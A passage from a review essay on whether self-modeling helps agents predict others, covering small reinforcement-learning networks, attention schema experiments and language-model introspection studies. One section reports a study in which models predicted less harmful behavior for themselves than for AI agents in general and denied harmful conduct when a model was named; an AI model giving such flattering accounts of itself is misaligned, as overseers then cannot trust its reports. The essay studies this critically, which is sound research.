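Any effect is likely to be small, because only part of a gain in self-knowledge carries over, through projection, into accuracy about others. The trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, roughly what the Perspective course may have achieved. The three groups would total about 750 people, more than twice as many as took part in the whole ReSource Project.

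## Small neural networks given a model of themselves

Researchers can add a self-model to an artificial network, change little else, and score each agent separately, which is hard to do with people. Most of the studies so far date from 2018 to 2024 and used tiny networks in toy worlds, so they are a poor guide to what current AI systems can do. They are more useful as controlled tests of whether an agent that models itself predicts others better, or becomes easier for others to predict.

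### Reading a partner with one's own policy

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents that infer a partner's hidden goal by finding the goal that would have made the agents themselves act as the partner did. In one game, two agents, each with a secret color, move around a grid containing coins of three colors. The team gains points for coins in either agent's color and loses points for coins in the third, so each agent needs to work out its partner's color from the partner's moves.

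An agent's policy is the network that chooses its moves. Here its inputs are the state of the grid, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the partner's goal. After each of the partner's moves, the agent does the following:

1. It runs its own policy from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped.
2. It calculates how likely the policy would have been to make the partner's move.
3. It adjusts its guess at the partner's goal to make that move more likely, without changing the policy.
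4. It repeats the adjustment, usually ten times in all, and uses the result to choose its own next move.

The agent looks for the goal *z* that maximizes π(*a* | *s*, *z*), where π is its own policy, *a* is the partner's move, and *s* is the grid as seen from the partner's position.

Across three games, these agents correctly identified the other player's goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes. In the coin game, they earned more than agents with no model of their partner and more than two kinds of agent that learned to predict the partner's next move. The agents that predicted moves were right about half the time, but still collected as many coins of the useless color as of their partner's color. The advantage was smaller in a game where one agent had to hold a door open for the other. In that game, an agent could use its own policy to infer its partner's goal only after learning to play both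 roles.

This is literal simulation, but it doesn't require a self-model, because the agents run their policies without representing how those policies work. Also, the move-predictors had no explicit guess at the partner's goal, so the winning agents may have benefited from having one rather than from using their own policy to find it. A fairer comparison would be with agents that infer goals using a separate network trained only on the partner's moves.

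The agents in a more recent study, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), do have a simple self-model. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies those predictions to what it observes happening to others. In one game, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever, and if three of the five agents pull at once, each agent standing at the door gains 10. Agents that value only their own rewards never learn to pull. Agents that also value others' predicted rewards reach the best possible total of 17 points, the same as agents that can see everyone's true rewards. They can predict the reward another agent gets at the door because they have learned it from their own exits.

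In that game, everyone earned the same rewards for the same events, so projection gave the right answer. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a game in which agents have to clean a river, for no reward, so that apples will grow. They made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents that judged others by their own rewards produced about as many total points as agents that saw the true rewards, and shared them more evenly. But even the agents that saw the true rewards didn't give more apples to those who valued them more, so the game couldn't show how much harm comes from assuming that others value what you value.

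In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) used a network trained to collect food as the starting point for a system that had to imitate another agent. That agent was heading for the edge of a grid while a decoy wandered at random. The system learned to imitate the agent despite the decoy, but the paper reports no comparison with a system that started from scratch, so it is unclear whether starting from a trained agent helped.

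### Predicting others without a self-model

At DeepMind, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018, *Machine Theory of Mind*) trained an observer network that had no goals and never acted. It watched other agents move around grids and learned to predict what they would do. One part of the network summarized how an agent had behaved in past episodes, another summarized the current episode, and a third used both summaries to make predictions. After training on 120 agents, the observer could infer from a few episodes whether a new agent was blind, whether it had a memory and which object it preferred.

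The researchers then gave the observer a version of the false-belief task. An agent saw its favorite object but had to go somewhere else before collecting it. When the agent got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If this happened out of its sight, the agent was as likely as before to head back to where the object had been, like Maxi going to the cupboard. The observer could see the swap but correctly predicted that the agent would behave this way, even when no swaps had occurred during the observer's training.

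The observer may have learned something simpler than that agents have beliefs, such as that they respond mostly to what is near them. Its predictions changed gradually with distance instead of abruptly at the edge of the agent's view, which fits this simpler explanation. In a later experiment, the observer learned to predict where agents would report objects to be, but it needed many examples of such reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that people might get comparable examples from metacognition, since they have some access to their own beliefs. If so, self-knowledge could provide labeled examples that help people learn to infer what others believe, even if they don't simulate anyone. The researchers didn't test this idea.

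Agents can also learn about their partners without a component designed to model them. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a simple memory to make soup in a shared kitchen. Their partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. The agents were rewarded only for the team's cooking. They still worked well with partners whose speeds they had never encountered, and the researchers could read a partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a simple classifier.

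When agents couldn't assign jobs, their memory contained much less information about their partners, less even than the memory of agents trained with only one partner. Having a use for the information seems to have been what mattered. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't check whether their agents had also formed some model of themselves, but the DeepMind observer had no behavior of its own to model. These two studies therefore count against the prerequisite claim, at least for predicting goals, abilities and simple mistakes. They don't show whether a self-model would have helped.

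### A model of one's own attention

One self-model that might help is a model of attention. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of the body to control movement. The theory predicts that attention is harder to control without this model, and that the brain uses the same machinery to model other people's attention. This would help us predict what they will do, because people mostly act on what they attend to.

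In artificial networks, attention is a set of scores that determine how much each part of the input affects later processing. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) gave networks a schema that predicted the output of the network's attention and produced a mask of ones and zeros that switched some of the attention scores off. They compared this design with four others, including one with attention but no model of it, in a game where a team tries to keep away from ghosts. The schema design did best in this game and in another about cleaning a maze.

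Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and the advantage marginal. Premakumar and colleagues later overstated the finding, citing the study as showing that an attention schema "greatly improves performance" in cooperative settings. Neither game required agents to predict each other's attention, and an agent that simply noticed ghosts sooner would have raised its team's score.

Liu's team also tried removing or rearranging parts of the schema. A version that predicted its own attention but had no mask was not among the two best, which suggests that self-prediction alone wasn't enough and that controlling attention mattered. Later work has pursued the control side of the theory. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds a schema into transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to manage their attention rather than to predict other agents.

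### Why predicting oneself might make a network simpler

A self-model might also help others by making the network that has it simpler, since a network can predict its own activations more easily if they are simple. For example, if a unit's activation is always 3, the network can predict it perfectly by always answering 3.

Premakumar and colleagues looked for such simplification in their self-predicting networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring each network's complexity in two ways. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. Roughly, if the share of nearby weight settings that raise the network's error by less than ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, then λ is the threshold.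 A low λ means many settings work about equally well, so the network doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights.

Self-modeling lowered both measures in all three tasks. The threshold generally fell further when self-prediction counted for more. Accuracy changed little, except that the two smallest digit networks classified digits poorly when self-prediction counted most.

The self-models in this study may have been very rudimentary. In the digit and review networks, the layer that predicted activations received those same activations as input, so in principle it could have copied them without making them any simpler. The networks became simpler anyway, perhaps because copying takes time to learn and regular activations are easier to copy in the meantime.

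The study also didn't test whether other agents would find these networks easier to predict. The networks were about as accurate as before, so an observer who saw only their answers might notice little difference. Simplification doesn't require a self-model, either. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) puts similar pressure on a network by training it so that a separate network can compress its activations.

### Telling real attention from scrambled attention

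Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano tested social prediction directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained networks, with and without a schema like Liu's, to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then used some networks as senders, recording each sender's attention scores as it classified new images, and shuffled the scores to make a scrambled copy of each recording.

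Other networks, the receivers, had to learn to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones. The researchers froze all but the final block of each receiver, so it had to rely mostly on what it had learned from classifying images. Each receiver judged senders that had learned a different pair of categories from its own. The table shows accuracy averaged over 27 scores for each combination, where guessing would give 50%.

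| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender has a schema** | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| **Sender has no schema** | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Having a schema mainly made a network easier for other networks to read. Averaged across the table, a schema in the sender raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, while a schema in the receiver raised it by 6. Both effects were statistically significant, with a partial eta squared of 0.57 for the sender and 0.09 for the receiver.

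The benefit to receivers also depended on the sender. A schema in the receiver added 10 points when the sender had one too, but less than 2 when it didn't. If a network had learned about attention in general by modeling its own, the schema should have helped with both kinds of sender. Perhaps the attention of senders without a schema was too hard for any receiver to judge. Or perhaps a schema helps a network judge only networks that resemble it, as one would expect from projection.

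Farrell and colleagues considered whether the schema simply gave networks more capacity to learn a second task. They took networks trained on one pair of image categories, retrained them on another, and found no significant difference between those with a schema and those without. This result makes a general learning advantage less likely, but it doesn't address a more specific problem with the recordings.

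### Whether the mask could explain the result

The senders' recordings differed in more than whether the sender had modeled itself. Ordinary senders provided raw attention scores, while senders with a schema provided scores after the mask had set some to zero. The researchers then scrambled the masked scores.

For example, suppose a picture is divided into four patches with attention scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A mask that switches off the second and fourth patches leaves 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0. Shuffling might turn this into 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. If the mask usually switches off the same patches, a receiver can identify the shuffled scores by checking where the zeros are, without knowing anything else about how the sender's attention works.

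The results fit this explanation. Receivers did barely better than chance with unmasked scores and much better when the scores contained zeros, so ordinary attention seems to have given them little useful information. The mask is a less obvious explanation for why receivers with a schema did better than those without one. Their own layers had learned to use masked attention, which might have made them more sensitive to such patterns, but this is speculation.

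Graziano could reply that the mask is part of the schema, since in his theory the brain uses the schema to control attention. If controlled attention is more regular, a schema does make agents easier to read. But a network can have sparse, regular attention without any model of itself, so the result wouldn't show that self-modeling is what helps.

Four further kinds of sender would help to settle this:

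- a network with a mask that never learns to predict its own attention
- a network that predicts its own attention but has no mask, like the version Liu's team tried
- a network with the full schema whose scores the researchers record before the mask changes them
- an ordinary network whose recorded scores the researchers mask afterwards, always in the same places

If receivers judged the ordinary network with added zeros as well as the full schema, the zeros would be enough to explain the result. If they judged the network without a mask better than an ordinary one, learning to predict itself would have made that network easier to judge. The published study includes none of these controls.

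### Coloring a picture together

In their last experiment, Farrell and colleagues had pairs of networks color an image. On each turn, both networks chose pixels without knowing what the other was about to choose. They shared a reward

R = 0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*)

where *n* is the number of newly colored pixels and *m* the number that both networks chose on that turn. Overlap is therefore costly, and a network that can predict its partner's choices can avoid it. The researchers trained each type of team 15 times. The table shows averages over the whole of training.

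| Team | Reward | Overlapping pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks have a schema | 2.04 | 54.51 |
| One network has a schema | 1.91 | 54.89 |
| Neither network has a schema | 1.76 | 57.79 |

These differences are harder to attribute to the mask, because partners saw each other's colored pixels, not each other's attention scores. But the mask affected which parts of the image influenced a network's choices, so it could have made those choices more regular.

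In teams that paired a network with a schema and a network without one, the network with the schema learned to color few pixels, while its partner colored more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, which colored few pixels as a precaution because it couldn't predict its partner. If they are right, the schema helped by making the network that had it easier to predict, and did little to help that network predict others.

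A simpler explanation is that the networks overlap less because one of them chooses fewer pixels. If two networks choose *n*₁ and *n*₂ pixels at random from an image of *N* pixels, they will overlap on about *n*₁*n*₂/*N* of them. With 1,000 pixels, choices of 100 and 200 would overlap on about 20. If the first network cuts its choice to 50, the expected overlap falls to 10, and its partner can safely color more pixels without predicting the first network's choices. Ruling this out would require comparing each team's overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

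The teams in which both networks had a schema provide better evidence of coordination. After about 15 rounds of training, they colored more pixels and overlapped less. But two networks that train together can settle on a fixed arrangement, such as one coloring the top of the image and the other the bottom. Pairing each network with a partner it had not trained with would show whether it is predictable to others in general or only to its training partner.

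### Scoring predictability directly

Researchers could use an outside observer to separate the two effects that a shared reward combines. They could train a network like DeepMind's observer to predict the next moves of agents with and without self-models, after watching each agent for the same number of turns. The observer would have no self-model and receive no reward from the game, so any difference in its accuracy would have to come from the agents it watched.

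The comparison should include agents that are equally simple for other reasons, such as a penalty on large weights. If the observer predicted these just as well, self-modeling would be only one of several ways to make an agent predictable. The agents should also be equally good at the game, because an agent that does nothing is easy to predict.

Agents can also become easier to predict by modeling their partners. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent estimates what its partners currently believe about its goal and can act to make that goal clearer. This requires a model of how others see the agent, which is different from a model of its own attention or activations. The agent can also choose which partners to make its goal clear to, whereas a network that has become simpler may be easier for everyone to predict.

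That difference matters when interests conflict. In another of Raileanu's games, two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients, and only one could finish its recipe. Agents that inferred their rival's goal won about 75 to 80% of the time against agents that didn't, so having a goal the rival could infer was a disadvantage in that game.

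## Whether language models know themselves better than they know other models

Language models readily describe how they think and what they would do. Such a description might draw on information only that model can access, or on the large amount of text about AI systems now in its training data. The cross-prediction control, in which a second model also tries to predict what the first will do, can help distinguish these two sources.

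### A second model as the control

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would say "Fuji" should reply "u". Asking about a property of the answer stops a model from passing the test by just completing the sentence. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

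The experiment had four steps:

1. Record how Llama 70B, a model from Meta, answers thousands of prompts.
2. Train Llama on 30,000 questions about its own answers.
3. Train OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's answers.
4. Test both on predicting Llama's answers to new kinds of prompt.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so neither model was simply better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data about Llama didn't close the gap.

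The models' self-predictions also kept up with changes in their behavior. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts too. On those prompts, its self-predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. Nobody had told it what its new answers would be, so it can't just have memorized facts about itself.

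Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Llama may start to work out how it would complete the sentence, then report the second letter of its answer. GPT-4o is a different network, so it can't run the same process, and thousands of examples of Llama's answers don't fully make up for that. If this is right, Llama has privileged access to its own answers without needing a description of itself.

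Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because a long text is too much to simulate before replying. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time.

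### Similar models and the same model

If Llama predicts itself by simulation, a model that closely resembles Llama should predict it nearly as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is always most similar to itself, so predicting itself better than a very different model can is weak evidence of introspection. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training.

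Their test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, as the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. They also asked it in words which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored each reply. Then they correlated every model *A*'s stated preferences with every model *B*'s direct preferences, including its own, and fitted

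correlation = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (similarity of *A* and *B*) + *b*₂ × (1 if *A* and *B* are the same model, otherwise 0)

If models introspect, a model should predict itself better than similarity alone would explain, making *b*₂ positive. Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of nearly identical models about as well as they matched its own.

This doesn't overturn Binder and colleagues' result, because their models predicted themselves poorly until trained to do so, and Song and colleagues did no training. An experiment could combine the two approaches by training a model very similar to Llama on Llama's answers, then testing how well each model predicts Llama on prompts the two answer differently. If Llama still predicted its own answers better, similarity couldn't be the whole explanation.

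In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. Learning from a thermometer that one has a fever wouldn't count, because anyone could read the thermometer.

They applied this to "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. But software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network had little evidence of the setting except the text.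 Failing this test is therefore weak evidence about whether models can introspect on what happens inside them.

### Predicting what would change an answer

Users may want to know why a model did something, for instance whether it agreed with them only because they had hinted at the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied predictions of such causes. An AI investigator searched real conversations for odd behavior and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the investigator renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

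Karvonen and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to read a conversation and say whether a particular edit would change a model's behavior. They trained two copies of each model on 23,944 examples each, one copy on examples about itself and the other on examples about the other model. For both models, the other model's copy predicted the behavior as well as the model's own copy did. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, did about as well as any of them by reading the conversations, without this training.

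These questions may leave less room for self-simulation than questions about a single letter. To answer one, a model would have to simulate its response with and without the edit and compare the two, and responses in real conversations are long. The result may not be final, though, since Belinda Li and colleagues found a self-advantage with the same pair of models when the only edit was to remove a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that models need more training before it can show up on such varied questions.

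The training still improved Qwen's predictions. Before it, Qwen predicted in nearly every case that removing a hint would change its answer. Afterwards, its predictions were right about 86% of the time when the hint was the user's opinion of someone's behavior, and about 65% of the time for hints about multiple-choice questions. It had not been trained on either kind of hint. This generalization is unusually broad, but the improvement may not come from introspection.

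Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, using nine kinds of question. They score a model by how much it beats a rule that ignores the example and always predicts the typical result. The comparison matters because if a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time.

Current models beat the rule by modest amounts, and the most capable models weren't always the best predictors. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one task would call at least one function from a list of built-ins, but the code did so in one attempt out of five. Rewarding correct predictions improved overall scores in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of questions they hadn't trained on. The improved models were not consistently better at predicting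 themselves than at predicting other models.

### A theory of AI assistants

Asking what a model would do matters most when its behavior could be harmful. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models from six companies on nine evaluations covering demographic bias, giving in to users, ability, cheating to earn reward, misuse, lying under pressure, breaking policy and harmful behavior by agents. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were three leading models, each tested with and without written reasoning.

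Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a behavior under different conditions. For example, one measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models then predicted their own rates, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions. A model that correctly predicted it would give in more often on law than on physics would score well even if its predicted percentages were too low.

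A model can know something distinctive about itself only if its behavior differs from other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know as

distinctive share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for ability, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, but up to 0.97 for whether agents followed their policies.

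The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's behavior, averaged over models and evaluations.

| What the predictor was told | The model's predictions about itself | The model's predictions about capable AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

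With the exact questions, the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 was not significant, so asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. The 0.35 for other models is slightly inflated because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. In a fairer comparison, which took models one at a time, each model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with another model's.

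Models predicted their own behavior better when they saw records of it, but the benefit didn't depend on the records being their own. Models that saw their measured behavior in other conditions scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, an outside predictor given the same records, scored 0.28. Other models' measured behavior was a better guide to a model's behavior than any of these predictions, with a correlation of 0.53.

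Models predicted more favorable results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted lower rates for themselves, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On the ability test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the main results, but the bias is consistent enough that a model's claim that it wouldn't do something harmful deserves little weight.

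Some of this may be reluctance rather than ignorance. On one test of harmful behavior, models denied nearly everything when the question named any particular model, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to get more candid answers but found little hidden self-knowledge, though they couldn't rule it out.

Item-informed self-predictions still correlated weakly with behavior (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after the researchers allowed for how other models behaved. This could be self-knowledge, or the model may have noticed something in the questions that the other models' average didn't capture.

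Leading models described themselves no better than smaller models did on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, though the study could have missed a modest improvement. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior, the models improved at the specific kind of prediction they had practiced. But training also changed their behavior, so some of what they learned was about how they had behaved before training.

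These results resemble what Carruthers expects of people, who he thinks work out their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. The models seem to draw on common beliefs about how systems of their kind behave, like the outsiders who explained Nisbett and Wilson's experiments as well as the participants did. But Carruthers also thinks that people have extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech. The nearest equivalent in a model is probably its written reasoning. With reasoning turned on, two of the three leading models made better predictions about themselves, but their predictions about AI agents in general improved just as much.

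How often a model will give in to users is a disposition, not a current state. Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism wouldn't reveal people's dispositions either. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report its answer to one prompt because that answer forms in the network as it processes the prompt. A rate over hundreds of prompts isn't represented in the network at any one moment. This explanation would reconcile their results with Binder and colleagues' success on short answers, and suggests looking for introspection in what a model is currently processing.

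### Reporting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the internal activations of models made by Anthropic, where he works. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

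Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials with the most effective settings. A trial counted only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have learned about the injection by reading its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also didn't make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable.

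In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It seems to have checked its earlier activity, not just whether the word fitted the conversation. Lindsey altered the internal evidence directly, unlike the choice-blindness experiments, which misled people with a photograph in their hand.

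Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, the state it describes must cause it, the cause must operate inside the model and not through the model's earlier words, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. His experiments are good evidence that the successful trials met the first three requirements, but he acknowledges that the fourth has only indirect support. The models also missed most of the injections and embellished their reports with details that nobody could check.

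Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a more modest explanation, that models detect something unusual without knowing that it is happening inside them. In Lindsey's main experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt instead of an injection. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

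They couldn't test the same Claude models, which may do better. Detecting an anomaly would not explain how Opus 4.1 named the injected concept, but an injection also makes a model more likely to mention that concept. A model that detected an anomaly and was more likely to say "bread" could therefore produce a correct report. Still, an observer who saw only the prompt could not detect the anomaly and would not become more likely to say "bread". If introspection just means learning about oneself in a way that outsiders can't, noticing an anomaly in one's own activity may qualify. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model also represents the activity as its own.

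Singh and colleagues' reanalysis of another kind of experiment is more damaging, because they found that privileged access wasn't needed to explain the results. Ji-An and colleagues had shown that models could learn from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels at least as well from the words of the input alone. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

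### Training models to read their own signals

If models rarely notice their internal states, perhaps they can learn to. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) first found that Lindsey's yes-or-no question doesn't work for small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, injecting a concept raised the chance of "yes" just as much when the question was whether people can breathe underwater. So they injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and asked the model which one.

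Training raised the accuracy of Llama-1B, a very small model, from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing would give 10%. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The average score on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. At the most favorable settings, the trained model got every trial right, while the untrained one did no better than chance. Some of the skill may have transferred, but the average gives little reason to think the model learned a general way of reading its own activity.

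Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report small internal signals, such as how active a particular unit was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate. But when the researchers artificially changed the signal, the reports often did not change with it, especially for signals late in the network. The models had learned to infer the signal from other things that usually accompany it. A man might similarly estimate his blood pressure correctly from how stressful his day has been, but miss the effect of a new pill.

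Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by changing the signals at random during training and teaching the model to report the changed values, so it had to use the signals themselves to do well. Its reports then matched artificial changes more closely and were usually a little more accurate on ordinary text, with larger gains on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali.

However, the skill carried over to new positions in a text but not to units or layers that the model hadn't been trained to read. The model had real access to an internal signal, but this is very far from knowing what it believes or is likely to do.

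### Acting on one's own ignorance

None of these studies also tested its models on tracking what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) did so with 28 models, using a text game. The model plays a character in a room where people put objects into containers, move them, and come and go. At the end, the model is told that one player will have to name what is in a container. It can then ask someone for information, tell someone something, or pass. A player's team gains one point for a correct answer and loses half a point for asking or telling.

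If the model's teammate has to answer but was out of the room when the object changed, the model should tell the teammate what is there now. If the model has to answer but left the room before the others did, it should realize that its information may be out of date and ask. Ten human players did well at both.

Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 performed at chance on every task. More recent models matched the human players at tracking other players' knowledge, but none did notably better than chance at recognizing when their own knowledge might be out of date. Models that did well on one task about other players tended to do well on the rest, but scores on the self-knowledge task were unrelated to scores on any of those tasks. With written reasoning, some recent models also reached human level on self-knowledge.

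The scoring makes the self-knowledge task harder to interpret, because a model that knows it is unsure can still be right to pass. Suppose the model saw a stapler go into the bag, then left, and now thinks there is a probability *p* that the stapler is still there. Passing earns *p* points on average, and asking a teammate who knows earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Asking is better only if *p* is below 0.5, so a model that thinks the stapler probably hasn't moved is right to pass.

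Ackerman's follow-up test avoids this problem by asking six models directly what each player knew. The models averaged 95.0% on questions about the teammate's knowledge and 61.5% on questions about their own. When the game listed what every player knew or believed, a similar group of models took the right action on the self-knowledge task 91.9% of the time. So the models understood the rules but had trouble working out that they might not know something.

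The models' difficulty may not be specific to knowing themselves. When a teammate's belief is out of date, the story describes the object being switched. When the player's own belief may be out of date, the story can't describe the switch, because the player wasn't there to see it, so the model has to consider events that the story doesn't mention. Ackerman notes that children also don't understand this kind of ignorance until after the age of five. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the same stories from the viewpoint of a character called Anna and ask whether Anna knows what is in the bag. If models wrongly said yes, that would suggest they have difficulty with unseen events regardless of who missed them.

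It is also unclear whether the player's ignorance is the model's own. In one sense it is, because nobody has told the model what is in the bag and it could only guess. But the player's ignorance follows from the rules of the story, and any reader could infer it from the same text. A model can therefore recognize it without introspection, as long as it can treat "you" as another character with a limited view. This is a kind of self-modeling, but it differs from judging whether one remembers the capital of Mongolia, and a model could be good at either without the other.

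With that qualification, the game provides some evidence against the prerequisite claim, because models that didn't realize their own information might be out of date could still tell when a teammate's was.

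## Training introspection to improve user modeling

A language model knows much that its users don't. If it treats its own knowledge as common knowledge, it will explain too little. Training it to recognize its own knowledge, assumptions and biases might stop it from attributing them to the user. The best argument for this training is that the benefit could be very general. A tutor that knew it tends to skip algebra steps could correct for this with every student it taught, whereas learning what one student knows helps only with that student.

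*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone simulate them with its own thinking process. To avoid projecting, the machine would need to know which of its responses are unusual.

Suppose an AI tutor is showing a student called Sam that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction. It assumes that √2 = *p*/*q*, so *p*² = 2*q*², which makes *p*² even. It then writes "so *p* is even". This step needs a reason, which is that an odd number times itself is always odd, but the tutor finds it obvious and moves on. To help Sam, it has to do three things:

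- notice that it relied on a fact it didn't state
- judge whether Sam knows that fact
- explain the fact if he doesn't, and leave it out if he does

Introspection would mainly help the tutor notice a missing reason rather than judge whether Sam knows the fact, which depends on Sam. Even for noticing, the tutor could instead check each written line, as an editor would.

The benefit therefore depends on which skill is the bottleneck. If the tutor notices 60% of its gaps, recognizes 70% of the noticed gaps that would confuse Sam, and explains 90% of those, it fills 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 38% of the gaps that would confuse him. Perfect noticing would raise this to 63%. But if the tutor already noticed 95% of its gaps, perfect noticing would add only 3 percentage points.

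### Which of the three skills models lack

AI tutors seem to be better at solving problems than explaining them. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) tested several models on Nepal's school curriculum. Kimi K2 scored 95% for correct solutions but 78% for clarity, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 explained things unclearly about 9% of the time. The models skipped logical steps and used university vocabulary with fifth-graders. However, an unclear explanation doesn't show which skill the model lacked.

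Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested judgment more directly. They asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions in medicine, English and math, and compared the estimates with real students' results. The rank correlation averaged only 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, and GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study, reached 0.34. The more advanced models tended to overestimate the students.

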